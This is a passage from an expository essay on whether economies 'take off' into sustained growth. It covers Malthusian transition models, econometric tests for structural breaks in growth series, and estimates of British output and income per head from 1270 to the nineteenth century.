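where w is the wage, r is the rental price of capital and θ is capital's share of factory output. The right-hand side is what it would cost to make one unit in a factory with a productivity of 1. In a Malthusian economy wages and rental prices stay constant, so this cost never changes, while factory productivity keeps rising. Sooner or later it passes the threshold. The switch requires no new policy and no faster invention.

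Hansen and Prescott chose their model's numbers to match English history before 1800 and rich countries after 1945. Land's share of farm output is 0.3. Farm productivity grows by about 0.09 per cent a year and population by 0.3 per cent, which fits the Malthusian rule that productivity growth equals land's share times population growth (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Factory productivity grows by 1.2 per cent a year. In the simulation, the share of labour and capital on farms takes three 35-year generations to fall below 1 per cent, and output per worker grows faster and faster during the switch.

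Growth in the model therefore starts on a definite date, but no particular event on that date causes it. This result depends on the strong assumption that factory productivity grew about thirteen times as fast as farm productivity for generations before anyone ran a factory. No output series could confirm that assumption, because an unused technology produces no output.

*On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023) solves a simpler version without capital, in which the path of growth is easier to see. Income per head grows at a constant rate until the first workers leave the farms. Its growth rate then rises continuously towards that of factory productivity. On a logarithmic chart, the line starts to curve at that date but has no corner, so it could be impossible to see exactly when an economy left stagnation.

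The speed of the change depends on how much land matters, which the model measures by α. The share of workers in farming shrinks each year by the difference between the new and old growth rates, divided by α. Suppose the old rate is zero and the new one is 2 per cent a year. If α is 0.3, growth reaches 1 per cent in about 13 years and 1.8 per cent in about 39. If α is 0.7, reaching those rates takes about 51 and 120 years. The same theory can therefore produce a change nearly as quick as Rostow's take-off or one that lasts more than a century.

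Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke also used the model to date the start of the transition. They took the decline of farm employment in recent decades and projected it back to the year when everyone would have worked in farming. This gives 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1875 for the United States and 1965 for India. The calculation used no historical income figures, yet British and American growth was higher after these dates than before, and rising. But the projection yields a date for any country with a falling farm share, whether or not it had a distinct starting point. The British date also cannot be literally right, since the share of English workers in farming began its long fall around 1600, according to estimates cited by Bouscasse and colleagues.

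### Showing that an economy stagnated

Both theories begin with stagnation, which a researcher may try to establish with a test that fails to reject zero growth. By itself, that result is weak evidence, because a test on a short or erratic series will often fail to detect slow growth among the fluctuations. It is better to decide beforehand on the smallest growth rate that would matter, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it.

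Take 0.1 per cent a year as that rate. It adds about 10 per cent to income in a century and 65 per cent in five. Some possible results would be:

| 95% interval for annual growth | Does it exclude zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30% to 0.40% | No | The data cannot tell stagnation from growth |
| −0.04% to 0.05% | No | Stagnation |
| 0.02% to 0.06% | Yes | Growth, but too slow to matter |
| 0.15% to 0.35% | Yes | Growth that matters |

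An ordinary test against zero would give the same result for the top two rows, but only one is evidence of stagnation. In the third row, the test rejects zero even though the economy was stagnant for practical purposes.

The English productivity estimates are a borderline case. In their main model, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero growth before 1600, with an interval from −1 to 1 per cent a decade. Over the 350 years from 1250, those limits correspond to a fall of 30 per cent and a rise of 42 per cent. As they acknowledge, the 0.4 per cent a decade that follows from Kremer's population figures is well within the interval. They can rule out anything like modern growth, but not the slow progress that a Malthusian economy would turn into population.

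More detailed records, such as annual figures for the same centuries, would not narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty comes from lasting shocks to productivity and not from gaps between observations. In their simple model, these shocks push productivity up or down by about 3 per cent in a typical decade. With 35 decades of data, the standard error of average growth is at least 3 / √35, or 0.5 per cent a decade, which gives a margin of about 1 per cent on either side. Ruling out growth of 0.4 per cent a decade would take more than 2,000 years of data with shocks of the same size.

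Showing that growth changed also requires an estimate of the difference between the earlier and later rates, with its own uncertainty interval. Growth can be distinguishable from zero after some date but not before it even if the rate stayed the same, because the later estimate may be more precise. For England, the interval for growth after 1600 is 1 to 4 per cent a decade, which meets the interval for the earlier period at 1 per cent.

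The choice of threshold can decide which pattern a region fits. Hansen and Prescott note that the English real wage was the same in 1264 as on average in 1750–1800, and that even a modest rise over 536 years would mean an infinitesimal growth rate. A doubling over that time would also be only 0.13 per cent a year, though few people would call a doubling of income stagnation. Galor places Western Europe before 1820 in the Malthusian epoch and calls its growth of 0.14 per cent a year sluggish. At that rate, income per head nearly tripled, from between $400 and $450 in the first millennium to $1,204 in 1820. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent a year, Western Europe was already growing, and its acceleration after 1820 was a change from one positive rate to another. Africa, with about $418 a head in 1820 and almost no growth over the previous eight centuries, is a better candidate for a move out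 of stagnation, if Maddison's figures for it are reliable enough.

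## How can a series be tested for a break in its growth?

To test for a takeoff, a researcher has to estimate growth before and after some date and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce. A date at which growth changes is called a structural break. Econometricians have long had a test for a break at a date they know beforehand. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) describes later additions: tests for breaks at unknown dates, ways of estimating those dates, and tests that distinguish a bent trend from a series with permanent shocks. Whether shocks are permanent matters most, because it can change the data needed from about fourteen years to 250.

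### A trend with a bend

The usual model is a segmented trend, made of straight lines on a logarithmic scale. With one break at date T, it is

log y_t = a + g·t + d·(t − T)·D_t + u_t

where D_t is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards. Growth is g before the break and g + d after it. The last term, u_t, is noise, which includes harvests, wars and measurement errors. A researcher can add a term c·D_t, which lets the series jump at T, so that the model does not mistake a level shift for faster growth.

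Subtracting each year's value from the next gives a version in growth rates:

growth in year t = g + d·D_t + e_t

The bend has now become a jump in average growth. In both versions, the hypothesis of no takeoff is that d is zero.

### Testing a single date

Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. It fits the model twice, once with d fixed at zero and once with d free, and compares the squared residuals, which measure how badly each version fits. If S₀ is their sum without a break and S₁ their sum with one,

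F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] / [S₁ / (n − m)]

where k is the number of parameters that may change, n is the number of observations and m is the number of parameters in the larger model. A break always improves the fit a little, so the question is whether it improves it by more than chance would.

If using two averages instead of one for 200 annual growth rates lowers the sum of squared residuals from 1.00 to 0.97, then F is 6.1, with k = 1 and m = 2. The 5 per cent threshold for one parameter and a long series is 3.84, the square of the usual 1.96 standard errors. A value of at least 6.1 would occur by chance only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

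That calculation is valid only if the date comes from outside the series, such as the year of a law or an invention. Someone who tests 1780 because the graph turns upwards there has already used the data to choose the date.

### Searching every date

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that researchers calculate the statistic for every possible date and keep the largest value. For decades few used the method because nobody had worked out the right threshold. As Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explains, standard theory fails because the break date is a parameter only if there is a break. Andrews derived the correct distribution, and Andrews (2003), a correction with the same title, gives more accurate 5 per cent thresholds:

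| Dates searched | One parameter may change | Two parameters may change |
|---|---|---|
| One date, mid-sample | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 70% of the sample | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 12.17 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Andrews obtained these values by simulation, so the first is 3.79 rather than the exact 3.84. Searching the middle 70 per cent, a common choice, raises the threshold to 8.68. The 6.1 in the example is then not significant even at the 10 per cent level, where the threshold is 7.12. If there were no break, a statistic at a single date chosen in advance would exceed 8.68 only 0.3 per cent of the time, so the search raises the chance of a false positive about as much as running sixteen independent tests. Hundreds of independent tests would raise it more, but neighbouring dates divide the series in nearly the same way, so their tests are not independent.

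These thresholds apply to a jump in average growth. A bend in a trend line needs different thresholds, because Andrews's theory assumes that the explanatory variables have no trend. Timothy Vogelsang worked these out in the 1990s. A significant result does not show that the change was sudden.

In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) measured how often a test finds a false break when researchers choose the date from the data but keep the ordinary threshold. Economists had suggested that the trend of American output had broken during the post-war period, perhaps with the oil shock of 1973. Christiano simulated 2,000 series with no break, half from a model in which shocks fade and half from a model in which they last. Testing the most promising date in each series at a nominal 5 per cent level gave a false break in 98 per cent of the first group and, after rounding, 100 per cent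 of the second.

The thresholds that would have kept false alarms at 5 per cent depended on how widely the researcher had searched:

| Choice of date | Threshold if shocks fade | Threshold if shocks last |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook value, date fixed in advance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Simulated value, mid-sample date fixed in advance | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Best date in 1973–78 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Best date in the 1970s | 8.2 | 10.5 |
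| Best date in the whole period | 10.2 | 12.7 |

(Christiano's statistic tests level and slope together and divides by two, so it is on a different scale from Andrews's.)

The largest test statistic in the actual data was 6.14, for a break in 1950. The probability of a value that large arising by chance was 0.3 per cent according to the textbook table, but accounting for the search across dates raised it to over 40 per cent if shocks fade and about 70 per cent if they last. The supposed break in 1973 was also no longer statistically significant after this correction.

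Christiano pointed out that a researcher who tests only 1973 may have got that date from someone who had looked at the whole series. The Industrial Revolution poses the same problem, since few economic historians come to a British income series without some idea of when growth is supposed to have begun. Treating their favoured dates as the result of a search is safer, but the stricter threshold this requires will miss more real breaks.

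### Several breaks

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals across all segments. Three breaks in 600 years of data allow almost 36 million combinations of dates, but these are all built from the same 180,300 possible segments. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes an algorithm that uses this overlap to find the best combination quickly.

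A test for one break can miss two that offset each other. Suppose growth rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent in 1650 and returns to 0.2 per cent in 1710. Average growth may then be similar on both sides of any single break. Bai and Perron's double maximum test avoids this problem by computing the best statistic for one break, for two, and so on up to a limit such as five, then taking the largest. A weighted version first rescales each statistic by its own threshold so that larger numbers of breaks are not at a disadvantage. In *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data*, Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund (2021) include this version in a software package.

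To count the breaks, researchers can test one break against none, then two against one, and continue until an extra break no longer improves the fit enough. In the example, this procedure might stop at zero. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with the double maximum test and, if it rejects the hypothesis of no breaks, starting the count at one. They also report a 2017 result by Yang that affects work on takeoffs. Estimating break dates one at a time is reliable for jumps in an average but not for bends in a linear trend, where estimating all the dates together is safer.

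Bai and Perron's method also requires each segment to have a minimum length. In a 600-year series, a 15 per cent minimum is 90 years and a 5 per cent minimum is 30 years, so an episode as short as Rostow's two-decade take-off could not be a segment of its own.

Another approach assumes that the economy moves back and forth between a few regimes, such as slow and fast growth, with a fixed probability of switching each year. *MSTest* (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2024) provides tests for the number of regimes in these Markov-switching models. The ordinary thresholds are also invalid for these models. If the chance of leaving fast growth is 2 per cent a year, fast growth lasts fifty years on average. After a true takeoff, the chance would be close to zero. But a series that has entered fast growth only once, and has not left it, contains little information about that chance.

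### A probability for each date

Bayesian methods replace the single best date with a probability for every date. The researcher gives each date k a prior probability p(k), before seeing the data, and calculates its likelihood L(k), which measures how well a break at k explains the series. If there was exactly one break,

probability of k = p(k)·L(k) / sum of p(j)·L(j) over all dates j

Adding up the results for a range of dates, such as 1760 to 1830, gives the probability that the break fell within it. If many dates fit almost equally well, each has a small probability, which shows that the break's date is uncertain.

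These probabilities add up to one even if growth never changed, because the formula assumes a break. To find out whether there was one, the researcher also has to calculate the likelihood without a break and compare it with the average likelihood over all dates and plausible sizes of break. Suppose there are 400 equally likely dates. Ten of them explain the data 100 times as well as no break does, and the other 390 explain them just as well as no break. The average is then

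(10 × 100 + 390 × 1) / 400 ≈ 3.5

so the evidence favours a break by 3.5 to 1, not by 100 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should end up at about 78 per cent. Averaging allows for the search automatically, so no special threshold is needed.

Whether a Bayesian test finds a break depends on the priors. A historian who puts most of the prior probability on the decades around 1800 will find a break there more easily than one who treats all dates alike. Allowing for implausibly large breaks makes a break harder to find, because it lowers the average likelihood of the model with a break. Historians should therefore choose the priors for both the date and the size of the break before looking at the series.

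### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

A trend-stationary series returns to its trend after a shock. In a difference-stationary series, which has a unit root, a shock moves the level permanently. One equation for the noise covers both:

u_t = ρ·u_(t−1) + e_t

Here e_t is this year's shock and ρ is the share of last year's deviation that remains. If ρ is below 1, deviations die out and the series is trend-stationary. A bad harvest, for example, might lower income for a year or two. If ρ is exactly 1, the effect of a shock is permanent and the series is difference-stationary. The loss of a colony might lower income permanently in this way.

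The two kinds of series can look almost identical for years. Christiano fitted a model of each kind to post-war American output. After an unexpected 1 per cent rise, the first model predicts that output a year later will be 1.3 per cent above the earlier forecast, and the second predicts 1.6 per cent. The effect then slowly disappears in the first model but stays at 1.6 per cent forever in the second.

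The usual test, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, starts from the hypothesis that the series has a unit root and checks whether it tends to move back towards a trend. Before the late 1980s, the test usually failed to reject a unit root in American economic data. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that a break in the trend can produce the same result without a unit root. If the true trend bends upwards and the researcher fits one straight line, the series will be above the line for decades, then below it, then above it again, and these long deviations look like permanent shocks. Perron proved that this error persists even with unlimited data.

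Perron then reran the tests, allowing for a drop in level in 1929 in a well-known set of fourteen American series and a slowdown in 1973 in post-war output. The tests now rejected a unit root in eleven of the fourteen series and in post-war output. On this evidence, the American economy had mostly fluctuated around a stable trend, and only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

But Perron had chosen both dates with hindsight and treated them as events from outside the model. Christiano found that allowing for a search for the break date weakened the rejection of a unit root in post-war output from roughly the 10 per cent level to between 15 and 30 per cent. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, searched for the date in seven countries' output and could not reject a unit root in five of them, including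 the United States, though Japan's output did fit a shifted trend. Perron's warning about ignored breaks still holds, but the evidence that shocks to American output fade is weaker than it first seemed.

This leaves a circular problem, since we need to know whether shocks last to test for a break, and we need to know about breaks to test whether shocks last. In 2001 Vogelsang proposed a test whose threshold is the same whether or not shocks last, and two better tests followed in 2009. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor take a weighted average of two statistics, one from the level of the series and one from its growth rates. Perron and Yabu estimate ρ and set it to exactly 1 if the estimate is close enough, which with 400 observations means above about 0.95. Casini and Perron report that the Perron–Yabu test is better overall at detecting real breaks.

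For a long income series, one of these tests is a better starting point than the standard Bai–Perron procedure on the logarithm of income. Ditzen and colleagues' software for that procedure, for instance, assumes the noise has no unit root. Converting the series to growth rates meets that condition, but loses a lot of information if shocks fade over time.

### How many years of data a takeoff needs

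Suppose growth rises from 0.3 to 1.0 per cent a year. The researcher knows the old rate and the date of the change, and annual noise has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. How many years must pass before the increase of 0.7 percentage points equals two standard errors?

If shocks are permanent, each year's growth is the true rate plus a new shock. Average growth over n years has a standard error of 5.5/√n, so

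n = (2 × 5.5 / 0.7)² ≈ 250 years

If shocks are independent deviations from a trend, the researcher can fit a line to the level of the series. The standard error of its slope is about 5.5 × √12 / n^1.5, which gives

n = (2 × 5.5 × √12 / 0.7)^(2/3) ≈ 14 years

The difference is so large because permanent shocks accumulate, while deviations that vanish within a year don't. After fourteen years at the new rate, income is about 10 per cent higher than it would have been at the old one. If the deviations are temporary, the noise is still no larger than at the start. But the total of fourteen years of permanent shocks has a standard deviation of 5.5 × √14, or about 21 per cent, which easily hides the gain.

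Most real series probably lie between these extremes. The next table keeps the new annual shock at 5.5 per cent and varies the share of a deviation that remains after a year.

| Share remaining after a year (ρ) | Years until the rise equals two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 14 |
| 0.5 | about 21 |
| 0.8 | about 36 |
| 0.95 | about 80 |
| 1 | about 250 |

Much of the increase comes between 0.95 and 1, two values that are very hard to distinguish with a century of annual data. A researcher may therefore be unable to say whether eighty years are enough.

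These figures give only an even chance of detecting the break, because when the true increase is exactly two standard errors, the estimate falls below that threshold half the time. For an 80 per cent chance, the wait rises from 14 to 18 years with independent deviations, and from 250 to 500 with permanent shocks. The figures also treat the old growth rate as known, though no one knows it exactly. If it has to be estimated from the same series and shocks are permanent, the researcher needs about 500 years on each side of the break for an even chance. An unknown break date raises the requirement further, because Andrews's threshold of 8.68 corresponds to 2.95 standard errors instead of two.

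If shocks are permanent, failing to find a break in a few centuries of noisy data is little evidence against a takeoff of this size. Larger changes are easier to detect. A rise of 2.8 percentage points, four times as large, would need a sixteenth as many years of data, or about 15.

### Evidence for a break and evidence for its date

A test can find strong evidence of a break in growth while leaving its date very uncertain. The usual estimate is the date that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals, and only observations near the break help much in estimating it. Adding another century of data at either end improves the estimates of the growth rates before and after the break but barely narrows the range of possible dates.

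For a jump in average growth with independent shocks, a formula by Bai gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of

estimated date ± 11 × (standard deviation of growth / size of the jump)²

With the figures from the example, the range is 11 × (5.5 / 0.7)², or about 680 years in either direction. The formula is approximate, but this range is longer than most historical series. Dating the break to within 25 years either way would require a jump in growth of about 3.6 percentage points.

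*Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures by Hansen (2012), tests for breaks in American GDP growth from 1960 to 2011. The best estimate for the date of a break in a model of growth was the end of 1980, but many other dates fitted nearly as well. Bai's method gave a 90 per cent interval from 1979 to 1982. An alternative by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller gave 1981 to 2011, which leaves out the best estimate. The variance of growth, however, clearly fell in 1983, from 14.8 to 4.9, and Bai's interval for that change covered only three quarters of a year. According to Casini and Perron, Bai's intervals are too narrow when breaks are small, while Elliott and Müller's are more reliable but sometimes cover the whole sample.

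Small breaks also bias the estimated date. Baek (2020), in *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models*, simulated a series of 100 quarters in which average growth fell by 0.29 percentage points after the thirtieth, with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The estimated dates clustered near the beginning and end of the series. A break placed there leaves only a handful of observations on one side, and their average can differ enough from the true mean by chance to look like a break. The simulated break was about 0.36 times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with only 0.13 times in the takeoff example.

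Baek's remedy gives less weight to dates near the ends of the sample, which amounts to assuming beforehand that breaks are less likely there. For postwar American growth, the weighted method dates a slowdown to the early 1970s whichever sample period is used, while the ordinary estimates range from 1952 to 2000.

### Breaks near the ends of a sample

Most tests exclude the ends of the series from the search, but this does not solve the problem Baek describes. In the simulations, the estimates gathered at the edges of the permitted range instead. Excluding the ends can also rule out the date of interest. If a researcher searches the middle 70 per cent of an English series from 1270 to 1870, the last possible break date is 1780, before Rostow's take-off begins. The researcher then needs either a series that continues past 1870 or a wider search with a higher threshold.

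Hidalgo and Seo (2013), in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, developed a test that can detect a break anywhere in a series. To detect a break in the last few observations, Andrews proposed a test that compares them with every earlier stretch of the same length. This second test is closer to what someone watching for a new takeoff would need.

### Noise that is not independent

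If good years tend to follow good years, a series contains less information than its length suggests. If the correlation between successive growth rates is 0.3 and shrinks over longer gaps, the true standard error of average growth is 36 per cent larger than the usual formula implies. A test at the 5 per cent level that uses this formula then gives false alarms about 15 per cent of the time.

Tests for a break are also less reliable when the size of the fluctuations changes, as it often does in historical series because surviving records improve and harvests come to matter less. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when volatility changes or the explanatory variables are highly persistent. They recommend a "wild bootstrap", which calculates a threshold for the particular series by creating many artificial series without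 a break. The method typically keeps each year's residual in its place but reverses its sign at random, so that volatile periods remain volatile.

In Hansen's GDP example, the probability of so large a statistic arising by chance rose from 0.8 per cent with Andrews's thresholds to 10.6 per cent with a bootstrap, and the apparent break was no longer significant. Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal Break Tests for Large Linear Time Series Models*, found a further kind of dependence that standard corrections miss in models with many parameters. Correcting for it could change the conclusion about whether the relationship between oil prices and output had shifted. Their result matters less for a simple trend with one or two changing parameters.

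Correcting for serial correlation can also hide a real break. A large jump that the model leaves out keeps growth above or below its average for decades, which looks like strong serial correlation. The correction then raises the estimate of the noise, and in some tests the chance of detecting the break falls towards zero as the jump gets bigger. Casini and Perron therefore advise against tests that estimate the noise from a model without a break, and prefer Wald tests, such as Andrews's, which use a model that includes one.

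### Smoothed series

Historians often smooth annual figures to bring out the trend, but smoothing makes a sudden change look gradual. If growth jumps from 0.3 to 1.0 per cent in one year, a 21-year moving average centred on each year starts rising ten years before the jump and takes two decades to reach the new rate. Smoothing also creates serial correlation, because neighbouring averages share twenty of their twenty-one values.

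More elaborate filters blur sudden changes in a similar way, including the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which fits a flexible curve. Casini and Perron report that filtered series gave less precise break dates and weaker tests than a method that separates slow from fast movements within the test. A smoothed line is fine for a chart, but the test should use the original observations, which do not exist where the figures are interpolated.

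### Many series at once

Someone who tests twenty unrelated series at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one break where none exists. A simple safeguard is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.25 per cent. The count should include series the researcher tried but did not publish, and repeat tests with different starting years or versions of the same data.

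Agreement between series can be weak evidence of a break if the series aren't independent, as when scholars built an output series partly from wages. But when series are distinct and there is good reason to expect a common break, testing them together can detect a smaller change and date it more precisely than testing them separately. Casini and Perron describe methods for this, along with a test of whether the breaks share a date. A researcher should run that test before treating rises in wages and productivity, for example, as a single event.

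## Did output and income in Britain take off during the Industrial Revolution?

In the 1960s, the best figures for Britain seemed to show a takeoff in the 1780s, the decade in which Rostow said it began. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had published them in 1962, in the first study to apply national accounting to the Industrial Revolution. Pereira (2010) reports in *Localized or Generalized Growth?* that they estimated growth in output and industry at less than 1 per cent a year before the 1780s and 3.4 per cent a year during that decade. Later scholars cut these rates sharply and extended the record back to 1270. Their estimates still show an acceleration, but growth in total output and growth in income per head sped up about forty years apart.

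### Why the estimates came down

Deane and Cole themselves stressed slow and faltering progress since the late seventeenth century rather than a sudden event, as Berg and Hudson (1990) point out in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*. In Deane and Cole's account, growth gathered pace from the 1780s, until GDP was growing by about 3 per cent a year and industry by about 4.

Some of that extra pace came from Deane and Cole's methods, which *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) describes. For the eighteenth century, Deane and Cole assumed that each person ate a constant amount of corn, that commerce grew as fast as industry, and that rents and miscellaneous services grew with population. For the nineteenth century, they divided the incomes earned in each service by a price index. This change of method, in the middle of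 the Industrial Revolution, raised their estimates of growth. Crafts later showed that the new method made commerce appear to grow implausibly fast.

Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial output, the standard source for individual industries, exaggerated growth for another reason. Hoffmann had data for industries that made up only 56 per cent of industrial output. To cover the rest, he scaled up the weight of every series in proportion, so cotton and iron, which were growing far faster than most other industries, counted nearly twice. Suppose that these two made up 10 per cent of industry and grew by 8 per cent a year, while everything else grew by 1 per cent. Industry as a whole would then grow by

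0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.7 per cent a year

With Hoffmann's scaling, cotton and iron would have a weight of 10/56, or about 18 per cent, and the answer would be

0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 1 = 2.3 per cent a year

Knick Harley and Crafts noticed the problem independently in the 1980s. They used cotton and iron to represent only their own output and scaled up the other industries to represent the missing 44 per cent. Their joint estimates, published in 1992, covered only a few benchmark years. The table compares them with the annual series that Broadberry and colleagues built later.

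| Growth per year (%) | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, Broadberry and colleagues | Industry, Crafts and Harley | Industry, Broadberry and colleagues | GDP per head, Broadberry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 1760–80 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 0.57 |
| 1801–30 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 2.78 | 2.68 | 0.16 |
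| 1830–70 | – | 2.49 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 1.31 |

In both sets of estimates, GDP growth roughly doubled around 1780, and industrial growth did not approach 3 per cent until after 1800. Growth in GDP per head, by contrast, rose in the last two decades of the eighteenth century, slowed again, and passed 1 per cent only after 1830. The rate for 1801–30 is sensitive to the first and last years, and comparing ten-year averages raises it from 0.16 to 0.41 per cent, which is still below the rate for 1780–1801.

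The close agreement on industry is unsurprising, because Broadberry and colleagues reused most of the earlier series. Farming is a better check, because Crafts inferred farm output largely from the demand for food, whereas Broadberry and colleagues estimated crops and animals directly. Both methods give growth of about 0.7 per cent a year for 1700–1830. But for 1760–80, Crafts and Harley estimate 0.13 per cent a year, while Broadberry and colleagues estimate 0.83. The long-run rate therefore seems fairly secure, but the timing of growth within the period seems less certain.

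The lecture *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* notes that these revisions barely changed the estimated size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century. If Britain reached that size through slower growth, it must have been richer in the eighteenth century than Deane and Cole had thought. Some of the growth once attributed to the Industrial Revolution must therefore have happened earlier.

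### Annual estimates from 1270

To find out when, Broadberry and four co-authors extended the annual series back to 1270 in a 2015 book. They estimated output sector by sector. For farming, they used the crops and animals described earlier and subtracted seed and fodder. They took figures for wool and cloth from customs records and estimated leather and food processing from farm output. For construction, they combined cathedral building with an index of housebuilding. For commerce, they estimated how much farm and industrial output people sold rather than consumed themselves, then added overseas trade, shipping and finance. They took the relative size of each sector from a detailed account of the economy in 1841 and projected it backwards using output and prices. For the years before parish registers, they estimated population from the number of tenants on a sample of manors.

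Some figures in the series are not truly annual. The manor accounts stop in 1492 and the inventories of farmers' goods start in 1553, so farm output between those years is estimated from prices and real wages. Even for later centuries, estimates of the share of animals slaughtered were available only for 1700 and 1850. A break in or near such a gap deserves some suspicion.

Broadberry divides the history of income per head into four phases. Income per head stagnated until 1348, rose steeply until about 1400, stayed level until about 1650 and then grew. Its growth in the first half of the nineteenth century was slightly slower than in the fifty years after the Black Death or the fifty years after the Civil War. In those earlier periods, however, population was falling, which left more land and capital for each person, and such growth could not continue indefinitely. In the nineteenth century,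 income per head rose while population grew quickly.

Broadberry also emphasises that bad years became rarer and milder. This can raise average growth even if growth in good years is no faster. If an economy grows by 3 per cent in half of all years and shrinks by 3 per cent in the other half, its average growth is zero. If it shrinks in only 40 per cent of years, it grows by 0.6 per cent a year on average. A higher trend might therefore reflect greater resilience as well as faster progress.

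The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated national income by adding up what people earned. He found that incomes during the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years before. Adding up incomes should give the same total as adding up output, because every sale is income for someone. But most surviving wage records give daily pay, so calculating annual income also requires the number of days worked. Clark assumed this number was constant, so his estimates closely follow the daily real wage and miss any income people gained by working more. Broadberry thinks the working year grew longer between the fifteenth century and the Industrial Revolution, and calls Clark's series an unreliable guide to long-term growth.

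Broadberry has a stake in this dispute, but there is some separate evidence. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared the pay of workers on annual contracts with daily wages, and found that the implied working year became much longer. This result assumes that the two groups received equivalent pay, and scholars still disagree about days worked. The choice between Clark's and Broadberry's figures matters a great deal to whether Britain's growth counts as a takeoff. Modern growth followed centuries with no lasting gain on Clark's figures, although even Clark sees slow growth from about 1600, while Broadberry's figures show that British incomes had already risen well above their medieval level before the first cotton mill.

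### The trend in income per head

Crafts and Mills took the output-based series as reliable, extended it to 1913 and fitted a segmented trend. They put breaks at the beginning and end of the Black Death, in 1348 and 1352, and in 1663, 1707 and 1822.

| Period | Trend growth of GDP per head (% per year) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
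| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| After 1822 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

The intervals for trend growth in successive periods do not overlap, so each change is statistically significant. If 0.1 per cent a year is the smallest growth rate that matters, England was stagnating before 1663 and growing in every period afterwards. By that standard, the Industrial Revolution looks like a change from one positive growth rate to a higher one, more than a century after England escaped stagnation. Crafts and Mills link the break of 1663 to expanding overseas trade and the growth of London, which was the largest city in Europe by 1700.

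The growth of 1663–1707 can also be read as a long level shift. Income per head rose by about 44 per cent while population was stagnant or falling. Growth then slowed by two thirds, to a trend of 0.27 per cent a year, at which income takes about 260 years to double. At the growth rate after 1822, it takes 68 years. If a takeoff means the arrival of modern growth, there is good reason to prefer the later date.

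Another weakness of the 1707 break is that the data change at about the same time. The series switches from England to Great Britain in 1700, a different set of industrial estimates begins, and farm accounts replace inventories in 1720. These changes could make growth appear to slow, although there is no evidence that they did.

#### The Black Death as a level shift

Crafts and Mills estimate that the Black Death permanently raised GDP per head by 36 per cent but did not change its trend growth rate of 0.03 per cent a year. In the underlying data, GDP per head in 1700 prices rose from £6.07 in the early fourteenth century to £8.26 in the 1550s, also an increase of 36 per cent.

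That comparison alone does not contradict Malthus, because England had only 3.1 million people in the 1550s, against 4.7 million in the 1300s. A Malthusian economy would also be richer with a third fewer people on the same land. The early seventeenth century is a better test, because population had by then returned to its level of the 1340s. The simplest Malthusian model predicts that the gain should have disappeared by that point. The output series shows that it had not, but real wages had lost their gains by 1600, so the conclusion depends on the same dispute over days worked.

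The evidence for an unchanged trend is also weaker than it sounds. Crafts and Mills imposed the same growth rate before and after the plague, then tested that restriction against the data. The test did not reject it at the usual 5 per cent level, but would have at 10 per cent. When they let the two rates differ, the estimates were about 0.2 percentage points a year apart, several times the trend itself. The data cover fewer than eighty years before the plague, too few to estimate the earlier trend precisely.

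#### Dates chosen by eye

Crafts and Mills chose the breaks by looking at the series, starting from the periods that Broadberry and colleagues had described in their book. They then tried nearby dates and found that their original choices fitted best. They avoided automatic methods because these had uncertain properties when successive deviations from the trend are correlated, as they are here. But choosing dates by hand is also a search through the data, so their significance tests overstate the evidence for the breaks.

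The breaks are probably too large to be artefacts of the search method. Growth rose by 0.76 percentage points in 1822, about fifteen times the standard error of that estimate, and the rise in 1663 is about nine times its standard error. The dates are less certain. In 2013, David Greasley and two co-authors searched for exactly two breaks in the same estimates, extended to 2011, and found them in 1582 and 1853. Two breaks cannot reproduce a trend that rises, falls and rises again, and the extra century of data could make the second break appear later. Still, no independent search has confirmed 1663 and 1822.

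#### A flexible trend finds no significant change

Crafts and Mills also tried a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which lets the slope of the trend change from year to year, and found a broadly similar pattern. Trend growth per head was close to zero until the late seventeenth century, slightly positive before the Industrial Revolution, and highest in the mid-nineteenth century, at about 1.25 per cent a year. However, the standard errors were about 0.8 percentage points, and the differences in trend growth between any two dates were not statistically significant.

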